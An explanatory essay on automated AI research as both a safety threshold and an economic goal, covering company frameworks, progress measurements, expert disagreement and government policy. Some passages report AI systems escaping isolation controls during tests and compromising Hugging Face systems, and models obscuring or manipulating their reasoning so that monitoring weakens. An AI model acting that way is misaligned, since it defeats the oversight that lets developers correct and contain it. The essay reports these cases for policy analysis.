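# When a dangerous AI capability is also an economic goal

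## How can one AI capability be both a danger sign and a goal?

Automated AI research and development (R&D) is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, is trying to achieve it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target date of March 2028 for "an automated AI researcher", and *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published the same month, includes that system in the first of the company's three main goals. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists the same capability among the dangers. Under this policy, once a model can fully automate AI R&D, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards strong enough for such a model.

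These two statements do not flatly contradict each other. The goal is a researcher that works under human supervision, while the safety policy describes a system that outdoes human scientists or multiplies the pace of progress for months. A company could in principle reach the goal without crossing the danger threshold. But the two are points on one scale, so a step towards the goal is also a step towards the threshold. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, with little human work, is further along that scale. Fortune (2026) reported that many AI companies are pursuing it. OpenAI considers progress towards a safe form of it important to its mission, but admits that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely.

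Outside experts worry too. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) describes a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an "intelligence explosion", or runaway growth in machine ability, and 20 rated it a severe and urgent risk. The panel was small, but several companies take the possibility seriously enough to have included it in their own policies.

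A capability has a double role when some documents describe it as a warning sign and others describe it as a goal. Automated AI R&D is the clearest case. Skill in biology and skill in finding software flaws also have double roles, but these work differently.

### Thresholds and if-then commitments

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards are supposed to apply. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy listing its thresholds and the safeguards tied to them ("frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day). OpenAI's framework has two levels. Safeguards must be ready before the company releases a model at the High level, and while it is still developing a model at the Critical level.

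OpenAI tracks a capability as a danger sign only if there is a plausible path from it to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Tests must be able to measure the capability. The harm must not have been possible in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. None of these conditions concerns usefulness, so OpenAI keeps tracking a capability however valuable it is, and can still want its models to have it.

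Such policies are based on if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations aren't ready in time, the developer delays the model's release or, if necessary, its development. (Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the first companies to adopt such a policy.)

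Karnofsky gives the example of a model that could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe. He calls an ability like this a tripwire. A developer whose model has it may release the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer must also store the model securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, that probably means pausing development when early tests give cause for worry.

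Finding out whether a model has reached the tripwire is hard because nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would ask reasonably talented novices to produce a weapon with the model's help and compare them with a control group that had no model. Testers can instead use harmless stand-ins for the hardest laboratory steps or, far more cheaply, ask the model biology and chemistry questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions probably couldn't coach a novice well, but one that does well might or might not be able to. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by starting the safeguards when tests show that a model is near the tripwire.

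Such a commitment is attractive partly because people can accept it without agreeing about when the danger will come. It appeals to people who expect the danger soon, because they expect safeguards to follow, and to people who doubt it will ever come, because they expect to do little more than some testing. In a follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky added that the safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cause, counting the benefits lost when they delay or restrict good applications. This works best where a safeguard can preserve most of a capability's benefits.

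The format has spread quickly. METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous AI abilities, counted twelve companies with published policies by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds and eight contained conditions for halting development. The most frequently listed dangers were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI R&D. Most of these commitments were still voluntary at the start of 2026, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the *International AI Safety Report*, but a few jurisdictions had begun to turn them into law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and describe their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define risk tiers by what models can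 do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit both sets of rules. By August it was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Three kinds of double role

OpenAI introduces each of the three abilities it tracks by describing its benefit and then its danger. Biological skill can lead to cures, but it can also make weapons easier to build. Cybersecurity skill can be used to protect vulnerable systems or to attack them. AI self-improvement brings helpful capabilities sooner, but it also makes human control harder to maintain. The benefit and the danger are connected differently in each case, and the available safeguards depend on that connection. We can call the biological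 case "separable uses", the cybersecurity case "shared skill" and the self-improvement case "single event".

In most of biology, the beneficial and dangerous uses of an AI model can be separated. Asking how vaccines work is different from asking how to grow and disperse a pathogen, and a developer can answer the first question and refuse the second. METR reports that the AI company xAI built a test set of benign and restricted questions in biology and chemistry, and that its standard for releasing a model requires the model to answer fewer than one in twenty of the restricted questions. Such a test works only if someone can tell the two kinds of question apart. When the wording leaves doubt, the developer can consider who is asking, and answer a vetted laboratory more fully than an anonymous account. Some questions will always leave doubt, since a vaccine designer and an attacker may both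 want to know what makes a virus spread.

Filtering is unreliable. Users find phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get round a model's refusals, and Karnofsky's 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer described getting a model to refuse dangerous requests reliably, without refusing nearly everything, as an open problem. A filter also fails if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. Still, when a filter works, it removes much of the danger and leaves most of the benefit.

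Attackers and defenders in software security rely mostly on the same skills, because both have to find the flaw first. The defender then writes a patch, while the attacker writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Testers also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is real. A filter therefore can't easily tell whether a request to look for weaknesses in code is malicious. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, says the capabilities that help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities also help intruders exploit them.

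The developer can still choose who gets the skill and when. It might give a new model first to the people who maintain widely used software, then release it to everyone else some months later, after the maintainers have patched the worst flaws. OpenAI argues for equipping defenders during what it calls a "defender's window", before strong offensive abilities become widely available. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared also raised the possibility of tiered access or phased release for models with advanced cyber skills.

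Whether a head start is enough depends on how quickly defenders can use it. Karnofsky thought strong cyber models might help defence at least as much as attack, but he would not count on it in the short run, because a flood of newly found flaws could overwhelm the people who release patches. Restricting access can also backfire. Karnofsky points out that if developers forbid using their models for political persuasion, the advantage goes to whoever is willing to break the rule, so wide access may sometimes be the better safeguard. Something similar could happen in security if the rules kept out small defenders but not determined attackers.

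In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first of the company's models to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Choosing users carefully doesn't control what the model itself may do with that skill. OpenAI disclosed that, during internal tests with reduced safeguards, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

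With automated AI R&D, the benefit and the hazard are the same event. The user is the developer, who most wants the model to improve the next one. Suppose it works, and a year's progress takes about ten weeks. A better model then arrives more than nine months early, and the people who have to test it, secure it and write rules for it have ten weeks to do a year's work.

Karnofsky wrote that AI able to stand in for top researchers "could have extreme risks as well as extreme benefits". He noted that the top research teams in 2024 had no more than a few hundred people each, and that such a model might amount to adding hundreds of thousands. AI systems with other dangerous skills could then emerge faster than anyone could prepare for them. Rapid changes in method could make models more likely to develop harmful goals of their own, and a company or country with a lead of a few months might end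 up with vastly more capable systems than everyone else. All of this could happen without a thief or a terrorist, though either could make it worse.

In its policy, as quoted by METR, Amazon describes the benefit of automated AI research as the faster arrival of capabilities the world needs, and the hazard as the faster arrival of models that help with weapons and cyberattacks. Developers can partly separate the two by filtering the resulting models or restricting access to them, as they can with any other model. But filters take time to build and test, and faster research leaves less time for that. Developers could also try to use the automated researcher for safety work. OpenAI hopes it will help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. If it does, safeguards could keep up with the faster pace, but somebody would still have to decide how fast the rest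 of the research should go in the meantime.

The hazard depends on how fast capabilities grow compared with the means of controlling them, so the direct safeguards are limits on speed or scale. A developer can run fewer copies of the automated researcher, give them less computing power, require a period of testing between model generations, or stop. Protecting the weights is still worthwhile because it keeps a thief from setting off the same acceleration, but it does not slow the owner down.

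The safeguards that OpenAI attaches to its High level follow this pattern fairly closely. For biology, the company requires strong security and measures against misuse. For cybersecurity, it requires both and adds protection against a misaligned model when it uses the model internally on a large scale. For self-improvement, it requires only security, and treats the threshold as a sign that its larger investments in safety should already be well advanced. At the Critical level, it requires development to halt for all three until adequate safeguards exist. A developer can stop development for any kind of double role, but what it can do short of stopping depends on the kind.

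### Dual-use and export control

Technology like this is usually called "dual-use", meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, or both helpful and harmful ones. Fertiliser, for example, can feed crops or go into bombs. The term focuses on what someone chooses to do with the technology once they have it. That suits biology well, and it suits software security tolerably, because two people can use the same skill with different intentions. It suits automated AI R&D badly, because there may be only one use, by one well-meaning user, and the hazard comes with success. Anyone who thinks of automated AI R&D as dual-use will look for a bad actor and, on finding none inside the company, may conclude that good security has solved the problem. Google DeepMind's framework, in the passages METR quotes, defines the risk from models that speed up AI research as a risk of misuse. That definition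 covers a thief or a reckless customer, but leaves out a careful owner who moves too fast.

The closest legal precedent for handling a double role is export control, which requires exporters to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. The list often describes an item by a technical measure such as its speed. Officials consider what the item is, who will receive it and for what purpose, then grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Governments generally want their own firms to invent and sell these items, but they fear what certain buyers would do with them. Officials therefore have to set a technical limit in advance for a product that improves every year, while sellers press them to change it. Whoever sets an AI capability threshold faces much the same task. A ban on nerve gas offers less guidance because nerve gas has almost no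 commercial market. Governments have applied export controls to fast computers, encryption, hacking tools and, in June 2026, commercial AI models. The precedent fits best where the danger depends on who receives the item, as it does with separable uses and shared skills, but an export licence doesn't limit how fast a company may run its own automated researchers at home.

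## Who is automating AI research, and how far have they got?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each reported that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have also published details of how their researchers use AI, so most of what outsiders know is about those two companies. Most of the figures measure activity, such as code, hours and money, which is easier to count than progress.

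### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI set goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 it announced that it had met the first goal. By "intern" it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person still has to choose the problem and specify it. The 2028 system would need less of that help, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as one that could set its own research questions. OpenAI used its own measurements to decide that it had met the first goal, and it did not say in its announcement what result would count as meeting it.

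By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, which is the best-known figure in the announcement. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, writing and running code as it goes, and an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the researchers' working time. Kahn took the figure to mean three days of research output for each human day, but it measures only running time. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the count as one that spends eight hours solving a hard problem.

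The median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agents a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These figures are based on what an outside customer would pay, so they indicate how much researchers use agents, not what the agents cost OpenAI. "Researcher" includes everyone in the research organisation, such as people who manage projects or build infrastructure. In January the median researcher used agents only modestly, so heavy use has since spread beyond a few enthusiasts.

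Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had succeeded at their tasks, and grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Between January and July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. The classifier could judge only tasks with a discoverable outcome, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases, so the rates may not hold for research whose results are hard to judge. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, but the count doesn't distinguish one-line corrections from interventions that rescued the task.

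Agents at OpenAI now do a wider range of work than in January, when they mostly wrote code. They increasingly monitor training runs and give technical help, and one team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments after attendance fell. High-level planning is still a tiny part of what agents produce. The number of experiments per experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so agents don't account for the whole increase. OpenAI concludes that agents are meaningfully speeding up research, though probably by less than these measures suggest.

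OpenAI hopes that automated research will help with alignment, make advanced AI cheaper so that more people can use it, and produce better defences against dangerous AI agents. It also admits that it has no safe route to full recursive self-improvement yet, that safety work may not keep pace with capabilities, and that the benefits are not necessarily a reason to pursue *rapid* self-improvement. Its usage figures don't show how much of its own agents' work goes to safety.

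### The chief scientist's essay

On the same day, OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026). He wrote that internal results made him strongly expect that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He explained that OpenAI directs its research towards that because he believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier. The company even passes up work that would make its models better at mathematics. But he stressed that he was not saying the research community as a whole should greatly accelerate AI research.

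Pachocki's main worry is supervision. He says OpenAI's principal method of monitoring its models, reading the reasoning they write out before answering (their chain of thought), is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages in training, which makes its rule against supervising the reasoning itself less clear-cut. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing it out. He expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit progress.

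Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against other people's dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular, since the proposed defense against powerful AI is more powerful AI. That is a little unfair, because the argument works if somebody else would build the dangerous systems anyway. But it gets weaker if developers slow down together, which Pachocki also wants. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. OpenAI had already interrupted some of its own training that summer.

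### What Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, is the fullest account of automation at the company. As of May, Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

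A typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks this estimate is also somewhat high, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

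Several tests measure research ability more directly. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. The result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves, so it is more useful for comparing models and doesn't imply that real training would become 52 times faster.

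In another experiment, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

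Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred the April model's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for a model from the previous November. But when Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the human had chosen well, the second copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic concludes that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still lags well behind them in choosing goals.

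Bodkin and colleagues report that by August, Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's research and development work and at least "collaborating" on more than 90%. The terms come from a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. An AI leads a task when it does most of it from start to finish after a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this person doesn't have to understand the work to approve it. The 26% is compatible with the 80% because the first counts work that Claude leads and the second counts lines that Claude writes. Neither figure measures how much Claude could do without supervision.

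### Has AI progress sped up?

Automated research should make AI improve faster, but progress can evidently also speed up for reasons that have little to do with automation. Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into one index, and the best score on it began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, according to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That was before agents wrote much code, and it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

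Evidence of a second acceleration was mixed in the summer of 2026. IFP, a Washington think tank, compared the main sources in August. Anthropic's own version of the index put its new Mythos models on a higher trend line than their predecessors, but Epoch AI's independent testing showed no recent speedup. IFP also cited a simple forecast by METR that AI will have taken over more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, though this is not evidence that progress has already accelerated.

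Sources disagree about how quickly AI is improving on a common measure, the length of software task (in human working time) that it can complete. IFP says this length doubles roughly every seven months, while Anthropic says that seven months was the earlier trend and four is the recent one. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast.

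The most detailed evidence came in November, from METR staff who had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That baseline begins at about the time of the earlier acceleration, so the new speedup is in addition to the earlier one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

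The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's index, where scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included all developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to tests than its rivals', in which case 1.9 could be the better guide. The 1.4 figure is also closer to Epoch AI's finding, which dates from August.

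*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that the acceleration was not due to faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model. They tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. AI was still mostly helping people. According to a summary by Globaia, it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

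Readers cannot check much of this for themselves because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. As an outside group with eleven weeks of access, METR is a better source than a company describing itself. Its report makes an acceleration at Anthropic likely, but the size of that acceleration is much less certain, and the evidence for the industry as a whole is weaker.

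### Why faster tasks add up to less

Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code and its researchers report four times as much output, yet its models are improving only about twice as fast. Exaggeration probably explains part of the gap, but there would be a gap even if every number were exact, because AI speeds up some kinds of research work more than others.

Suppose a team needs 100 days to improve a model. It spends 60 days writing code and setting up experiments, 20 days waiting for computers to run them, and 20 days deciding what to try, reviewing code and interpreting results. Agents then make the coding and setup eight times faster, so that part takes 7.5 days. With the other 40 days unchanged, the project takes 47.5 days, and the team works about 2.1 times as fast overall. Even if coding and setup took no time, the project would still take 40 days, so the team could work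 at most 2.5 times as fast.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Here *p* is 0.6 and *s* is 8. The shares are only illustrative, so the result's closeness to METR's estimate is a coincidence.

The remaining 40 days can also grow. Anthropic found that as agents wrote more code, human review became a new bottleneck. If the extra code adds ten days of reviewing, the team's overall gain drops to about 1.7. Computing power can also run short, because agents may propose many more experiments that all have to share the same chips. But if AI takes on half of the original 20 days of judgement and review, the gain rises to about 2.7.

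Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate the speed of research from the amount of code. In the example, the team needs a fixed amount of code for each project, so its code output per day can't rise more than 2.5-fold either. An eightfold rise would mean that coding used to take up nearly all of a team's time, or that people now write much more code for each result. Kwa (2026) assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, tried several standard economic models, and found that coding agents alone at least doubled a researcher's output in all of them. The conclusion doesn't follow if the new code is wordier or less useful. Kwa presents it as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

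Controlled experiments would be more convincing, but they are becoming difficult to run. When METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, a growing number declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who benefit most may well be the ones who decline, so METR thinks its estimate is probably too low.

### Where the experts disagree

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research in July 2025 with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Builds AI* that participants often talked past each other because they had different ideas about how automation would proceed.

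One group expected AI to take over the team's remaining 40 days of work as well. Each improvement would help automate the next part of the work, and productivity would rise tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. A second group expected AI to take over more and more of the work, but thought the resulting improvements would be too small to keep the process going, so capabilities would level off. A third expected some of the 40 days of work to be hard to automate, which would keep progress at a manageable pace. Others thought new kinds of human work would keep appearing, so progress might be very fast but people would remain central to it.

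Toner and colleagues warn that more data may not settle the argument, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. If someone who expects slow progress points out that models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects fast progress can reply that the models only need better software tools. If those who expect fast progress cite the growing share of tasks that are automated, skeptics can answer that these tasks are the easiest to describe and check.

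METR's findings, which came more than a year after the workshop, are compatible with both sides' views. Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. But METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, where doubters would expect AI to do best, and there might be a harder obstacle ahead that isn't visible yet. IFP allows that even full automation might only keep progress at its current rate.

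The workshop participants also disagreed about what would happen outside the laboratory. Some thought it self-evident that an AI able to do AI research would be good at many other things. Others expected it to need costly new data for each field, or slow trial and error in the physical world. Such a delay could give governments time to respond, but it might also hide what was going on. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside it.

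## How do governments promote and restrict the same capability?

Governments are trying to automate research too, mostly in the laboratory sciences. In November 2025, the White House's *Executive Order 14363* launched the Genesis Mission, a US programme to speed up science with AI. The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers, leads the programme. It must join its computers, data and experimental facilities into a single platform, train AI models on federal scientific data, and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research workflows. It must also review which laboratories could let AI direct robotic experiments.

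### The Genesis Mission after one year

The Genesis Mission's best-known aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which would take growth of about 7% a year. That aim comes from a Department of Energy press release, as McKenzie reported in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (2025). The executive order does not include this target. It calls for yearly reports on publications, prototypes and other results, but increases in these would not show that productivity had doubled.

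The order gave the Department of Energy 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to list the available computing resources, 120 days to choose the first datasets and models, and 240 days to review the robotic laboratories. The department had 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge. It published *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) in February.

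Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) point out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that an executive order can't create new funding or legal powers. The order could direct the Energy Department to use its existing funding and powers, but anything much larger depended on Congress. For 2027 the White House requested $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers rejected the request. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work, and that Congress had not passed a budget for it as of late November. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that funding was limiting its impact. He has also disputed reports that his office is diverting other research money to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

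The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) gives the first-year results as 297 research projects at 369 institutions, a new supercomputer, and $2.5 billion worth of AI tools and computing from outside partners. The mission's list of challenges has grown to 33. Most of these figures measure inputs, and it is too early to know how much science the mission will produce.

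### Automating science and automating AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a risk threshold for AI that could take over everything a big, leading research team does, or make the team's work go far faster, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Its examples of such fields are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, and Genesis has projects connected with all four.

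Two documents that cover the same field conflict only if the same result would count as a success under one and call for stronger safeguards under the other. The table applies this test to the 26 original challenges in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*.

| Field in Anthropic's policy | Related Genesis work | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Deploying nuclear reactors at least twice as fast; fusion; planning the electric grid | Slight, because plants take years to build however fast the design work goes |
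| Robotics | Laboratories where AI directs robotic experiments | Slight, because the robots are tools for studying other things |
| Weapons development | AI agents that invent and test ways to purify plutonium; faster design and production for nuclear deterrence | Real, if the acceleration is large |
| AI itself | More efficient chips for AI; faster construction of data centres | Indirect, because the work supplies AI research without automating it |

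The plutonium agents are supposed to reduce months of development to days and pass only their best methods to scientists for review. If agents did as well across all weapons research, the government would have met its goal, and the result would also fit Anthropic's description of a threat. American officials would presumably reply that a stronger deterrent makes war less likely, but a rival government might see the same progress as the disruption Anthropic has in mind. Anthropic's own tests won't detect such a change for now, because they cover only AI research.

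The difference between automating laboratory science and automating AI research matters more for AI itself. An agent that designs a better fuel capsule for a fusion experiment doesn't get better at designing the next one. But if an agent finds a better way to train AI, the next agent may be better at finding further improvements. Laboratory science mostly lacks this feedback, and it often has to wait for physical experiments. None of the 26 challenges is to automate AI research.

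The separation isn't complete, though. Los Alamos National Laboratory has built a set of agents called URSA that plan research, write and run code, read papers and refine hypotheses. The Department of Energy says researchers have used it to discover materials and design fusion capsules. An AI researcher needs most of the same skills. Sokhansanj and Arnold also expect a successful Genesis Mission to generate data that help train more capable models. So the programme could speed up AI research without making that a separate project. The order does call for a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization".

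Some of the government's vocabulary makes the overlap look larger than it is. By October 2026, the Department of Energy was announcing awards to advance "Super Intelligence (SI) for science" (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). In its project descriptions, SI includes software that keeps a quantum sensor calibrated, which is a long way from AI that far surpasses people. A related 2025 law is harder to interpret. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that it gave the department $150 million for work that includes "self-improving" AI models, for uses such as chip design and new energy technologies. "Self-improving" could mean that the models learn from each new batch of laboratory results, or it could mean something closer to recursive self-improvement.

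### What the rules restrict

The restrictions in the Genesis order concern security. The department must protect classified information, meet cybersecurity standards, vet outside users and make them comply with export controls. These measures guard against thieves and careless or hostile users. The order sets no capability threshold and no conditions for slowing or stopping the work.

The rules for dangerous biology were also behind schedule when the mission began. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that a May 2025 executive order had called for a replacement for the government's withdrawn policy on risky pathogen research, and for revised screening of synthetic DNA orders. Parts of that work were unfinished in December, when the department was already preparing to combine biological data, AI models and automated laboratories. Restrictions elsewhere in the federal government have mostly been export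 controls, on chips and, in June 2026, on commercial AI models.

California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, both promotes and restricts AI. It sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster for AI research, and it regulates the largest developers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user. These developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight.

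The law does not mention automated AI research by name, and its focus on single incidents suits a cyberattack better than a year of AI progress too fast for anyone to follow. But a developer must follow the safety framework it publishes under the law, so it could bind itself to a threshold for automated research by including one in that framework. Six of the twelve company policies that METR compared list automated AI research or self-improvement as a danger. However, Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and covers compliance with laws such as SB 53 in separate documents, so a threshold in the policy isn't automatically legally binding.

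The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, requires signatories to assess the risk of loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists several possible causes, including models that improve themselves and models that create or improve other AI systems on their own. An appendix lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the capabilities developers should consider when identifying risks.

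Three months later the European Commission published a strategy for AI in science. The Commission planned to create RAISE, a shared European institute that would bring together computing power, data and researchers, and aimed to double annual spending on AI under the EU's main research programme to more than €3 billion. The two policies can coexist partly because the EU's AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. The exemption can cover a specialised protein model, but not a general-purpose model that a company also sells, even if a laboratory uses it only for science.

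China's AI Plus plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, puts science first among six areas for using AI. It calls for new AI-driven research methods and large scientific models, and sets a target of more than 70% adoption of intelligent devices and agents by 2027. It tells officials to prevent ordinary risks such as opaque models, false outputs and algorithmic discrimination. Loss of control appears in a separate document, a safety framework that a national standards committee updated in September 2025. That framework discusses AI that might copy itself, acquire resources and seek power, but it offers guidance rather than binding limits.

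### The Atomic Energy Commission

China and the United States have put promotion and restriction largely in separate documents. A further step would be to give the two tasks to separate agencies. The United States tried this with nuclear power, after first giving both tasks to one agency. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to help private companies build reactors and also to protect the public from them. The conflict affected the commission's research, because the division that developed new reactors also controlled much of the money for safety studies and favoured its own plans for an advanced reactor. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, experts from the commission's own laboratories questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work as the commission's rules assumed.

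Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its promotional work went to another agency. In 1977 that agency became part of the Department of Energy, which now runs Genesis.

The split gave safety staff their own leadership and budget, but it didn't immediately change how they thought. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the new regulator. It also thought the agency paid too much attention to licensing and too little to how people ran the plants. No American commercial reactor has had a core meltdown since. The reforms that followed the accident probably contributed at least as much to that record as the split did.

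Critics have the opposite complaint, that a regulator with no responsibility for the benefits of nuclear power will block too much of it. Power companies ordered few new reactors after the split, but orders were already collapsing in the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity weakened. The critics nevertheless persuaded lawmakers, and the government has partly rejoined the two mandates. A 2024 law told the commission to avoid unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power, and a 2025 executive order told it to consider those benefits and decide on new reactors within 18 months.

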